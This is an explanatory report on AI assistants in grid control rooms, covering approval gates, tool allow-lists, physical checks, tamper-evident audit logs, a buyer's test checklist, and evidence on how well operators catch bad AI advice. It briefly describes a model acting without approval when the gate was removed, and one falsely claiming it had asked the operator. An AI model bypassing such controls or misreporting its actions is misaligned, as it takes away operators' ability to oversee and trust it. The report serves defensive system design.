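An approval gate is a software check that blocks an action until an authorised person has approved that exact action. It belongs in the program that runs the tools, so it works even if the model has lost or misread its instructions. The gate only works if every route to the tool passes through it, so the model must not have its own login to the control system.

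A standard connection between a model and its tools may not include an approval gate, so a company has to check what each product does. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections, says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular form of interaction with the user.

### One request from start to finish

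Mylonas and colleagues built an assistant with a control layer between the language model and the digital twin. An operator might, for example, ask the assistant what would happen if a certain line failed at 18:00.

1. **The model proposes a tool call.** It must reply in a fixed format that a program can read, and it has only two options: request a tool or give a final answer. Here it requests the line-outage simulation and fills in the line and the hour.
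2. **The layer checks the permitted list.** The list contains nine tools, which retrieve data and notifications, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts. The layer blocks any other tool, even if it exists on the same computer.
3. **The layer checks the arguments.** Each tool has a schema, a definition of the arguments it accepts and their format. A request for 25:00 fails here, before any simulation starts. The layer also allows no more than five steps per question, so the model can't go on calling tools indefinitely.
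4. **The operator approves the call.** The layer treats three of the nine tools as having side effects: the line-outage simulation and the two forecasts. It pauses the request and issues a token, a code that permits one action. The token works only once, and only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. By default, it expires after five minutes. The operator approves with a separate control on the screen, because a "yes" typed into the chat would be just more text for the model to interpret.
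5. **The layer fills in the figures.** It turns the simulation's output into a list of facts, each with its unit, time and source, and numbers them F1, F2 and so on. The model can write "The highest loading is F1", and the layer inserts the value. If the model writes a figure itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary of the results instead.

Linking the token to the arguments limits the approval to a specific action. If the assistant could open lines, approval to open line A would not let it open line B. Without that link, an operator who approved one action could unknowingly authorise whatever action the model generated next.

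The token isn't linked to the state of the grid, which matters little for a simulation but would matter for switching. Suppose the corridor of lines A, B and C is carrying 980 MW at 14:00, and the assistant proposes opening A. Either B or C could then carry the full flow if the other failed. The operator approves at 14:04, when the flow has risen to 1,010 MW, which is more than either line can carry alone. The token is still valid, but the corridor would no longer be secure with A open. A gate for switching should repeat the simulation at the moment of approval and cancel the token if the result has changed.

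The last step also covers missing results. If a measurement is missing, the layer leaves it blank instead of counting it as zero. If the power-flow calculation finds no solution, the operator sees that the result is unavailable. A careless design could report "0 violations" here, and an operator could easily take that to mean the grid is secure.

### The test on a digital twin of the Greek grid

Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant on a model of the Greek transmission grid with 35 nodes and 46 lines, using historical measurements. They wrote 118 tasks. Some were routine questions about data and power flows, some needed several tools or an approval, and others involved impossible requests, missing data or failed services. They ran each task five times with their main language model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, which is small enough to run on a company's own hardware.

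The assistant completed the task in 93.7 per cent of the 590 runs, and the layer enforced four rules in every run:

- Only tools on the permitted list ran.
- No run exceeded its step limit.
- No action with side effects ran without approval.
- Every figure in an answer came from the simulation, the stored data or the checked arguments of the request.

The rules also held when the researchers tried hostile inputs.

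In a follow-up, three other language models completed between 89.8 and 92.4 per cent of the tasks, again without breaking a rule. The main advantage of putting the rules outside the model is that a company can change the model without relying on the new one to follow them. Even so, a few hundred runs without a violation can't rule out a rare fault, and many of the 118 tasks were variations on the same templates.

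The researchers also ran the tasks 354 times with the same main model but without the layer. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval. The data supported the figures in only 107 of 273 answers (39.2 per cent). The model chose the right tools in 95.2 per cent of routine runs, about the same as the 96.8 per cent with the layer.

The result of 45 out of 45 is weak evidence of how often a model would obey an instruction to ask first, because this version had no approval step. It does show that the gate was what stopped those actions. The 39.2 per cent figure reflects the loss of several protections at once. When the researchers removed only the two stages that summarise results and check figures, 93.2 per cent of the answers to a set of numerical tasks still had supported figures. A company that copies only one of these protections shouldn't expect the benefit of the whole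 set.

Other checks were also switched off, one at a time. With the schema check off, 18 of 36 malformed requests reached the tools, and with the step limit off, one run made 14 tool calls.

In another comparison, Mylonas and colleagues kept the layer but replaced the language model with a simple program that chose tools by fixed rules. The program completed 82.2 per cent of the tasks, against 94.1 per cent for the language model in the same round of tests. It failed every task that needed several steps, but the gap was otherwise modest. A buyer whose operators mostly ask routine questions should find out whether a well-designed menu would be enough.

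The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took nearly two seconds, so speed is no reason to leave the layer out.

### What can still go wrong

The test program played the operator and approved the assistant's proposals, so the study didn't measure human judgement. In three runs, the task asked for a simulation with two lines out, but the model proposed one with only a single line out. The gate correctly held each proposal for approval, and the runs counted as keeping the approval rule. A real operator would have had to notice that the proposal didn't match the task.

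The model can also give a wrong answer using genuine figures. In 11 runs, every figure had a valid source, but the model chose the wrong data or arguments, for example the generation forecast instead of the load forecast, solar instead of wind, or the hour next to the one requested. The screen showed the source and the time, so an operator could have spotted the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation to test whether operators notice such mistakes.

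The study is good evidence that the gate works as designed, but it can't show that the same design would be safe for switching, because none of the three gated tools could change anything on the real grid. A command such as "open line A" could pass the schema check and still overload line C.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) adds a physical check. Before releasing a command, the software simulates its effect and blocks it if it would overload a line, cut off part of the network, exceed a generator's limits or disconnect too many customers. Rafy tested the software on a 14-node network with 1,000 randomly generated proposals, and it blocked all 461 unsafe ones. This was expected, because Rafy had used the same grid model to decide which proposals were unsafe.

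In the more useful test, the check used wrong data. When the real line limits were 20 per cent lower than those in the grid model, it accepted 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. The mistyped limit for line A, 500 MW instead of 400, would be an error of the same size. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found a similar weakness in checks for distribution grids. Language models often checked their data without being asked, but not reliably, and a gate that relies on the same wrong data as the language model can approve a bad action.

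A grid company should have both a physical check and an approval gate, since they catch different mistakes. The physical check's simulation can test every contingency in seconds, while the operator may know from a telephone call that a line is out of service. The physical check is stronger if some of its data comes from a source the assistant doesn't use, such as line limits taken directly from the engineering department's records.

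### Keeping a record that people can trust

The audit trail in the Greek study records every tool call, blocked request, approval and answer, with the arguments and raw results, so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Mylonas and colleagues used it to check the four rules because a model's own account of what it did may be wrong. For example, it could write "I asked the operator" when it hadn't.

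The record must also be hard to alter without anyone noticing. Rafy's software gives each entry a digest, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous digest. If someone changes an old entry, the later digests no longer match. The company should keep a recent digest in a separate system, since someone with full access to the log could otherwise recalculate every digest to hide a change.

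In their survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) add that the company needs to keep versions of its policies and define who is responsible for what. In a control room, the record should therefore show which permitted list was in force and which version of the model was running. It should also keep the approval request exactly as the operator saw it, with the time of the grid data it used. Otherwise, an investigator might know that the operator approved opening line A but not whether the screen showed the flow as 980 or 1,010 MW.

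### What other grid assistants block

Many grid assistants are described as human-in-the-loop, which can mean anything from an approval step enforced by the software to a recommendation that someone is supposed to read. Three well-known projects show the difference.

**eGridGPT** comes from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, then called NREL. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow in which a digital twin simulates the model's suggestions and the software drops those that don't work. The operator can add complications, such as a failure of communication equipment. A second filter removes suggestions that could cause a major outage. The operator then chooses from the remaining suggestions, and eGridGPT can't carry out any of them itself.

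The filter in this design therefore keeps bad advice off the screen, and the tool can't act because it has no access to the controls. But an error in the grid model could also make the filter hide a good option, so operators should be able to see what it removed and why. The report's only experiment matched equipment names between two grid models, so it didn't test the filter. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, June 2026) presented an eGridGPT alarm dashboard that runs on local computers and assists the operator, among other roles.

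**GridMind** (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lets engineers request power-flow and contingency studies in ordinary language. Its tools only run calculations, so there is no action on the grid to block, and the paper describes no approval step. The software checks the format of the results and whether the calculation found a solution, and it takes reported figures from stored results. The prompt also includes an instruction never to invent figures.

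Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a feature article, says the system verifies all numerical results before showing them to the user. An example in the paper suggests this verification has limits. The assistant reported a solved case in which generation was about 374 MW below demand, which is physically impossible on a grid without another source of power. It rated the solution's quality as good but listed the gap as something to check. In a separate test, five of six language models gave the same five critical lines and a maximum overload of 137 per cent, while the sixth gave a slightly different set and 165 per cent. The software flags or reports such problems but doesn't block the answer, so the user has to catch them.

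**RTE's agents for grid studies** are at an earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a server that gives language models access to 34 tools from RTE's simulation software through the Model Context Protocol. An agent would propose a plan, and the user would approve it before the work began and again at each new stage. In early tests, an agent completed a contingency analysis on standard test networks and on grids the size of RTE's.

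Picault and Goubet want access to depend on the user's role, so that someone in grid operation can't use planning tools that change the structure of the network model. They also call for audit logs and explicit approval of critical actions. These are requirements for the future system, and no formal evaluation has been done yet. The server already filters out limit violations classed as unimportant, because a full set of results could be too long for the language model. The details are available on request, but a reviewer needs to know that the first summary is incomplete.

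| Assistant | What the software blocks | What people have to review |
|---|---|---|
| Greek study (Mylonas and colleagues) | Unlisted tools, malformed requests, side effects without approval, figures without a source | Whether the data and the proposed action fit the question |
| eGridGPT | In the design, suggestions that fail a simulation | All remaining suggestions |
| GridMind | Results in the wrong format or without a solution | All results and recommendations, including warnings about them |
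| RTE's study agents | No enforced approval yet | The study plan, each new stage and the results |

Published rankings of these systems call for some caution. Mylonas and colleagues, Rafy, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) each include a table comparing safeguards, and each gives its own system the best rating. The tables also rely on what other developers chose to report, so a blank may only mean that a paper did not mention a feature.

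### Acceptance checklist for a buyer

The buyer should run these tests on a simulated grid, using the exact version that the supplier intends to install.

- **Access:** Ask for a list of every tool the assistant can call and every login it holds. Request a tool that isn't on the list. It must not run.
- **Independence from the prompt:** Delete any "ask first" instruction, then request an action that needs approval. The action must still wait.
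- **Exact approval:** Approve the opening of line A, then try to use that approval for line B, use it twice and use it after it has expired. All three attempts must fail.
- **Chat messages:** Type "approved" into the conversation. Nothing should happen until an authorised person uses the approval control.
- **Changed grid:** Raise the simulated flow between the proposal and the approval. The software must repeat its check and withdraw the proposal if it is no longer safe.
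- **Source of figures:** Trace five figures on the screen back to the calculation and the time of its data. Then switch off the simulator and ask again. The assistant must report a failure and give no new figures.
- **Wrong data:** Enter a line limit that is 20 per cent too high and request an action that would overload the line. If the physical check passes it, the supplier must explain what else would catch the error.
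- **Failure of the gate:** Switch off the approval software. Actions that need approval must stop, and operators must still be able to control the grid through their normal system.
- **Audit trail:** Ask someone who wasn't present to reconstruct one approved and one blocked action from the log alone. Then alter an old entry in a copy of the log and check that the software detects the change.

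## What a human check catches and what it misses

An approval gate prevents a proposal from taking effect until the operator agrees, but the operator can agree to a bad proposal. The protection it adds depends on how many bad proposals operators notice, whether they have information that the tool lacks, and how many good proposals they reject by mistake.

### The arithmetic of approval

A hypothetical tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, and 40 of them are wrong. An operator who catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones lets 12 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 28 through. The audit trail would look much the same in both cases, because every action has a valid approval.

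Suppose that 10 of the 40 wrong recommendations come from a faulty measurement that also appears on the operator's screens. Checking those 10 against the screens will only seem to confirm them. The 70 per cent catch rate then applies to the other 30, so the operator catches 21 wrong recommendations and misses 19.

Operators also reject good advice. If they reject 5 per cent of the 960 good recommendations, they lose 48, more than the total number of wrong ones. Sometimes the operator only has to find another remedy by hand, and sometimes the company pays for redispatch it did not need. In the table, each good recommendation rejected counts as 1 unit of harm and each wrong one accepted counts as 10, so that the two kinds of mistake can be compared.

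| Check | Wrong ones accepted | Good ones lost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Operator catches 30% | 28 | 48 | 328 |
| Operator catches 70% | 12 | 48 | 168 |
| Operator catches 70%, but 10 errors also mislead the operator | 19 | 48 | 238 |
| Two such operators, both of whom must approve | about 13 | about 94 | about 220 |

The last row assumes that the two operators' mistakes are unrelated, except for those caused by the faulty measurement. Even so, the second operator helps little, because neither operator can see the 10 shared errors and together they reject more good advice. Giving a single operator a separate, correct measurement would help more, bringing the harm back down to 168.

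If accepting a bad recommendation did no more harm than losing a good one, requiring operator approval would increase the total harm. The better operator would make 60 mistakes, accepting 12 bad recommendations and losing 48 good ones, compared with 40 mistakes if the company followed the tool every time. At these rates, that operator's check is worthwhile only if accepting a bad recommendation does at least 1.7 times as much harm as losing a good one. For the operator who catches 30 per cent of bad recommendations, it must do at least 4 times as much.

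A more accurate tool raises this threshold. If only 4 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator with a 70 per cent catch rate would stop about 3 of them and still lose about 50 good ones. A wrong action would then have to do about 18 times as much harm as the loss of a good recommendation to justify the check. Opening a line on a stormy afternoon could easily meet that threshold, but starting another simulation would not. If a company requires approval for both, approving simulations uses up attention that the operator needs for the decision to open the line.

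None of these figures include cases where the tool should have given a warning but didn't. When line A's limit is entered as 500 MW instead of 400, the tool proposes nothing, so the operator has nothing to approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, as well as acting on its bad advice. Counting rejected proposals won't reveal missed warnings, so a company also has to go back through past congestion and check whether the tool gave a warning.

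### Mistakes that the operator shares with the tool

A catch rate is an average over very different errors. In the corridor of lines A, B and C, an operator might catch nearly all errors of one kind and none of another:

| Error | What the operator sees | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool proposes opening A when the flow is 1,010 MW | A plan that worked yesterday at 900 MW | A simulation, which shows C overloaded after the loss of B |
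| The tool uses the forecast for the wrong hour | Genuine figures with the wrong time beside them | Reading the time |
| The tool's grid model shows C in service during a repair | A normal-looking plan to open A | A telephone call from the crew |
| A meter on A reads 250 MW when the flow is 300 | The same 250 MW on every screen | The meter at the other end of the line |
| Someone has entered A's limit as 500 MW in the shared grid model | No warning, and a simulation that agrees | The engineering department's records |

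More care would help operators catch the first two errors. To find the other three, they need a source of information beyond their usual screens. A company reviewing how its operators check advice should therefore ask what information they used that the tool had not.

Agreement between the operator and the tool can also reinforce a mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the experimenters called "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. A grid operator who already thinks line A should be opened may likewise feel more certain when the tool proposes it, even if both relied on the same wrong limit.

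### The Turin and Dublin experiment

Researchers at the Polytechnic of Turin, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations ran one of the more detailed experiments on AI advice in a control room. The 92 participants worked in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, some were staff, and their average age was 25. Each had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults.

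The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The baseline group had a plain list of alarms and procedures on paper. The ranked-alarm group also used paper, but colours showed which alarms were urgent. The screen group had ranked alarms and could look up the procedures on a display. The AI group had all of this plus a tool that detected the fault, described its likely consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the plant's current state. For some steps, the tool also suggested an exact setting.

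In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant also had to reduce the pump's power. The hardest scenario began with a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating, during a flood of alarms, while a field operator went to fix the fault.

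*Managing the unexpected* compares each group with the next, using data from 87 participants:

| Aid added | Two tank scenarios | Reactor scenario with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked alarms | Few differences | Significantly fewer failures |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one scenario | No significant change in failures |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery in both, better outcomes in one | More alarms acknowledged, but no other significant difference |

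Participants responded much faster with AI. After the pressure control failed, they took an average of 276 seconds to make the first correct move without AI and 107 seconds with it. After the nitrogen supply failed, the averages were 267 and 63 seconds. However, adding AI did not significantly change the share of participants who failed in any scenario. The paper also reports better "overall performance" with AI in the tank scenarios, but that grade was based on how quickly participants recovered, so it reflects the same gain in speed.

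Only ranking the alarms significantly reduced failures. This supports testing an assistant against a well-organised alarm list, but is not strong evidence that ranking works better than AI. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also ran more than 90 statistical tests, of which about five would appear significant by chance alone.

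The AI group may have understood less of what was happening. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 of the participants with and without AI. Those with AI were faster and more accurate and found the task less demanding. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same. Those with AI scored lower on situation awareness, although the abstract lists increased awareness among the benefits.

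Some of the difference in situation awareness scores between participants who used the AI and those who didn't may come from the questions they were asked. The researchers questioned participants during each scenario and scored their answers. The list of questions, in Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues' *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), has separate wording for people using the AI. For instance, they had to explain what the AI's suggestion was about, while the others had to say which alarm to check first and why.

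*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants with access to the AI preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once. The AI's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, so the two lists did not match, and participants sometimes thought they contradicted each other. Their performance suffered, they trusted the AI less, and some stopped using it.

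A grid company could cause the same confusion if its tool proposes opening line A while the written procedure for that corridor starts with a call to the neighbouring TSO. The operator can't tell whether the proposal means the call is unnecessary or just omits it. Someone should compare the tool's usual proposals with the procedures before release, and the screen should show which steps the tool has skipped.

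Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. In the scenario with the failed nitrogen supply, the ranked-alarm group gave its paper procedures an average rating of 4.57, while the much faster AI group gave its procedures 3.98. Abbas and colleagues also describe a participant who ignored the AI, failed, and then gave it a high trust score, perhaps believing in hindsight that its advice would have worked.

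People also made errors of their own. Some participants missed the AI's suggestion at first or skipped a crucial step in it. One pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the reactor scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms.

The researchers designed the AI's advice to be right, which is the experiment's main limitation for judging human checks. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested settings as optimal and found that participants who strayed further from them took longer to recover. Someone who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have done well. The experiment therefore shows how much good advice can help and how people neglect or misread it, but not how often they would catch bad advice.

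The study also leaves open whether to automate more or less. Participants could no longer follow the suggestions precisely during the alarm flood, and Abbas and colleagues saw that either the system could act by itself in such cases or people could handle them by hand. In separate simulation runs, the software returned the plant to normal by itself, which favours the first option. But the researchers had trained it for these particular faults, so the runs don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

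### When the advice is wrong

PNNL's *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* and TenneT's user study examined how experts in grid control rooms work with particular tools. Medicine is the better source for experiments that measure how wrong advice affects experts, because researchers there can use images with a known diagnosis.

The most striking figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. It gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. The table converts the results into error rates:

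| Radiologists | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

If operators performed like the very experienced radiologists, they would let through about 22 of the 40 wrong recommendations, and if they performed like the inexperienced ones, 32. But this compares performance with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Part of the gap in performance comes from losing useful help, and only the rest is harm caused by bad advice.

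*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared their accuracy with and without AI. Correct AI support made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below what they achieved without AI. The wrong advice therefore led some people away from answers they would have found themselves.

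*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often AI advice corrected experts in pathology and how often it misled them. The experts first judged alone whether the tumour content of a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. On this measure, they would have done slightly better without the advice.

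The 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all 560 assessments. This figure can't be compared directly with the much higher error rates in mammography, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start, while the mammography rates cover only wrong suggestions. A supplier could truthfully report that "operators accepted bad advice in 3 per cent of cases" for a tool that was wrong in 4 per cent of cases, even though operators would have caught only a quarter of its mistakes. A buyer should ask what percentage of the tool's wrong recommendations operators accepted.

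In the same experiment, the share of correct judgements overturned stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. A count of mistakes would not show this, so a grid company should also record how large an overload each accepted mistake would have caused.

Telling people to be careful does little to stop them following bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people also corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A screen that accepts a plan with one click but requires a written justification for a rejection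 therefore discourages the check it is supposed to provide. If the company wants reasons for rejections, it should collect them after the shift or let the operator choose from a short list.

Experience reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. The very experienced radiologists still made errors on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, young pathologists were the most vulnerable to over-reliance. This matters for the rota because a new operator on a night shift may be the least able to overrule the tool.

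People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets were less likely than the public to accept bad advice, but their background did not seem to make them more likely to accept good advice. Training that only makes operators more suspicious could therefore raise the number of good recommendations lost above 48 without doing much about the 12 bad ones.

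### How far these results apply to grids

Some of the experiments probably exaggerate the danger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias had paid online participants to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Three studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, and four others with suitable experts and tasks found none. A grid operator has training, a stake in the result and colleagues in the room, so figures from online participants could be much too pessimistic. However, the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and they performed poorly.

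Grid operators can also test a plan in a power-flow simulation, whereas radiologists can't simulate a patient. This should help operators catch a larger share of errors in the plan itself, though not in the data, if they have time to run the simulation and do so.

Other differences make the operator's job harder. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, which often reminded the radiologists that the system could fail. An operator whose tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time may go weeks without seeing a mistake. The radiologists could also concentrate on one image, while an operator may be on the telephone about a different power line.

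Some of these differences suggest that grid operators would catch more errors than the medical figures show, and others suggest fewer, so they can't be combined into a catch rate for grid operators. The medical figures are still a good reason not to assume that a qualified person will catch most errors. A company that needs a catch rate for its risk assessment has to test its own operators, with its own tool, on recommendations it knows are wrong.

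### How checking weakens over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours, but an operator may use the same tool for ten years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation. But people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, and even a motivated person's attention fades after about half an hour.

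Bainbridge also described the loss of expertise that Marot and colleagues later feared in grid control rooms. Skilled operators who only watch an automated system may lose their skills. If a computer makes decisions because it can consider more data more quickly than a person, the person can't check each decision in real time. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

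In the earlier example, an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations a year from a tool that makes 40 mistakes, and so gets a wrong recommendation about every nine days. If an upgrade reduces the mistakes to 4, the operator gets one about every three months. The tool is much better, but an operator who used to catch 70 per cent of its mistakes may catch a smaller share now that they are rarer.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define these changes separately. The "immediate effect" is the difference the tool makes to people using it for the first time. The "habituation effect" is the difference between people who have used it all along and people using it for the first time. These two effects add up to the overall effect. The "skilling effect" is the difference between people who lose the tool after using it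 for a while and people who never had it.

Invented figures show why a company needs all of them. Suppose four similar groups of operators deal with the same 100 congestion cases at the end of a year:

| Group | Cases resolved well |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80 |
| Uses the tool for the first time | 90 |
| Has used the tool all year and still has it | 86 |
| Used the tool all year and has just lost it | 72 |

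The immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −4, so the overall effect is +6. The skilling effect is −8, so when the tool fails, the control room will perform worse than if the company had never bought it. A manager who saw only the overall effect would miss this and call the tool a success. Whether the tool is worthwhile depends on how often it is unavailable and how difficult the grid is to run at those times.

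As operators get used to a tool, they may instead learn where it is weak and get better at checking it, or they may start to ignore it after a run of false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They also assume in their definitions that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. That assumption fails for a language-model assistant that the supplier updates every few weeks, and its operators have to keep relearning its weaknesses.

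The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared only examinations done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

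That is a drop of about a fifth among experienced doctors, within months. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. Spotting a growth on a video is also a different skill from working out how to relieve an overloaded line. Even so, the result makes it risky to assume that an experienced operator's skills will last for years without use. A grid company can check for a similar decline by having operators work a few comparable simulated cases without the tool, both before it is introduced and every few months afterwards.

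### What operators know that a model does not

The case for keeping operators in charge rests on more than their ability to spot the tool's mistakes. Operators hear things that no database contains, recognise when a situation makes no sense, and can find a way through a failure that nobody foresaw. A model trained on past or simulated grids may be no help in such a failure, and its output may not show this. If this argument is right, a low catch rate on routine recommendations matters less, because operators are valuable mainly in rare emergencies.

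The overload that Koster observed at TenneT supports part of this argument. The forecast had missed the overload, and the operator improvised a remedy before anyone knew the cause. But a simple program could have found the cause sooner by comparing the plant's declared and actual output, so the control room needed the operator more for the response than for the diagnosis.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada, shows that outside knowledge does not always lead operators to catch a fault. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working that afternoon without its operators knowing. Over the next hour and a half, they lost several important lines. Other control rooms telephoned with signs of trouble, the kind of outside knowledge that people are supposed to contribute. The joint US–Canadian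 investigation found that the operators gave these calls too little weight, partly because their own screens showed no alarms.

FirstEnergy's operators had an independent source of information and still trusted the silent software. A control room can reduce this risk with a fixed rule. For example, if a neighbour reports a line out of service and the screen shows it in service, the operator treats the screen as wrong until someone at the substation confirms the switch position. The rule helps most when the operator is busy and would prefer to believe that all is well.

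Several people in a control room do not necessarily form independent opinions. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 held on to a wrong explanation of the reactor's condition for nearly 138 minutes. Individually, the operators knew enough to recognise that the reactor was losing coolant, but they did not put the clues together, and each person's acceptance of the shared explanation made it harder to question. At Chernobyl in 1986, the deputy chief engineer's authority discouraged subordinates from voicing doubts.

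An AI tool could make this kind of agreement more likely. If everyone on shift sees the same recommendation first, a supervisor who asks a colleague for a second opinion may only hear the recommendation repeated. It would be safer to ask someone who has not yet seen it, or to have the colleague start from the raw measurements and the day's telephone log.

These cases suggest that operators add most when they have information from outside the tool's data, take it seriously even when the screens look normal, and have time to act on it. The company controls several of these conditions. If operators have no time to answer the telephone, or have to justify every rejection to a supervisor who trusts the tool, the company will lose most of what they could contribute, even though it has kept them in the loop.

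## Testing the tool with operators and bringing it into service

A grid company can't use experiments in hospitals and simulated chemical plants to predict how many mistakes its own operators would catch, so it has to measure this itself. It can do so in stages, starting with tests that can't affect the grid and ending with real decisions. The head of operations, who signs the release, should write down the condition for passing each stage before it begins, because a team that has spent a year on a tool can find reasons to accept almost any result.

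### Five stages and their pass conditions

| Stage | What happens | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The tool works through past, simulated and deliberately damaged cases without operators | Its proposals keep the grid within limits in a full simulation, it flags the known congestion, and it stays above an agreed minimum when data is wrong or missing |
| Simulator sessions | Operators use the tool on a simulated grid, and some of its advice is deliberately wrong | Operators catch enough of the wrong advice, finish within the time budget and leave no limit broken |
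| Shadow running | The tool runs on live data while its output has no effect on operations | It handles an agreed number of real congestion events without an unsafe proposal or a missed warning |
| Limited use | A few operators use it for real decisions on a small part of the grid | Results are no worse than before, the team has dealt with operators' objections, and each shift has practised losing the tool |
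| Normal use | All trained operators use it for every permitted purpose | Permission lasts only while the monitoring results stay within agreed thresholds |

The simulator sessions should come before shadow running, even though shadow running takes no operators off the rota. The sessions often lead to changes in the screen or the advice, and if shadow running came first, the company might have to repeat months of it with the new version.

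Offline tests need to include damaged data because a tool can do well on clean data and badly on anything else. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes tests of a congestion-management agent against several perturbation agents, programs that imitate failures or cyberattacks. One of these programs cut the agent's performance to below 30 per cent of its normal level on all three metrics. The agent's performance could also drop, recover and drop again within a single run. A test should therefore record how long recovery takes as well as how far performance falls.

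No agreed standard exists for such tests on grids. *Test And Validation Framework For Grid Data Analytics* (2026) reports that a European project called GridData began work on one in June 2025. It covers congestion forecasting and four other problems, and combines quality-checked measurements from real grids with simulated data. Enlit's *How AI can be a trusted ally in Europe’s energy transition* describes a planned test facility, working with TenneT, that would let operators try to break algorithms on simulated grids. Until a standard exists, each company has to set its own pass marks, and different suppliers' test results may not be comparable.

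### What to measure

A company needs to measure several things in the same test session, because an operator who finishes quickly may have left a line overloaded, and one who reports a low workload may have checked nothing.

| Measure | How to take it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Split the task into small steps and score each as done alone, done with help or failed | Operators can complete every step and still choose a bad plan |
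| Time | Start the clock when the problem appears and stop it when the remedy is in place | Operators get faster when they have seen a case before |
| Remaining limit violations | Simulate the grid after the operator's last action and add up the excesses | The plan the operator studied may differ from the one they carried out |
| Workload | Ask for ratings after each case, and record heart rate or performance on a second task | Ratings and physical measurements may disagree |
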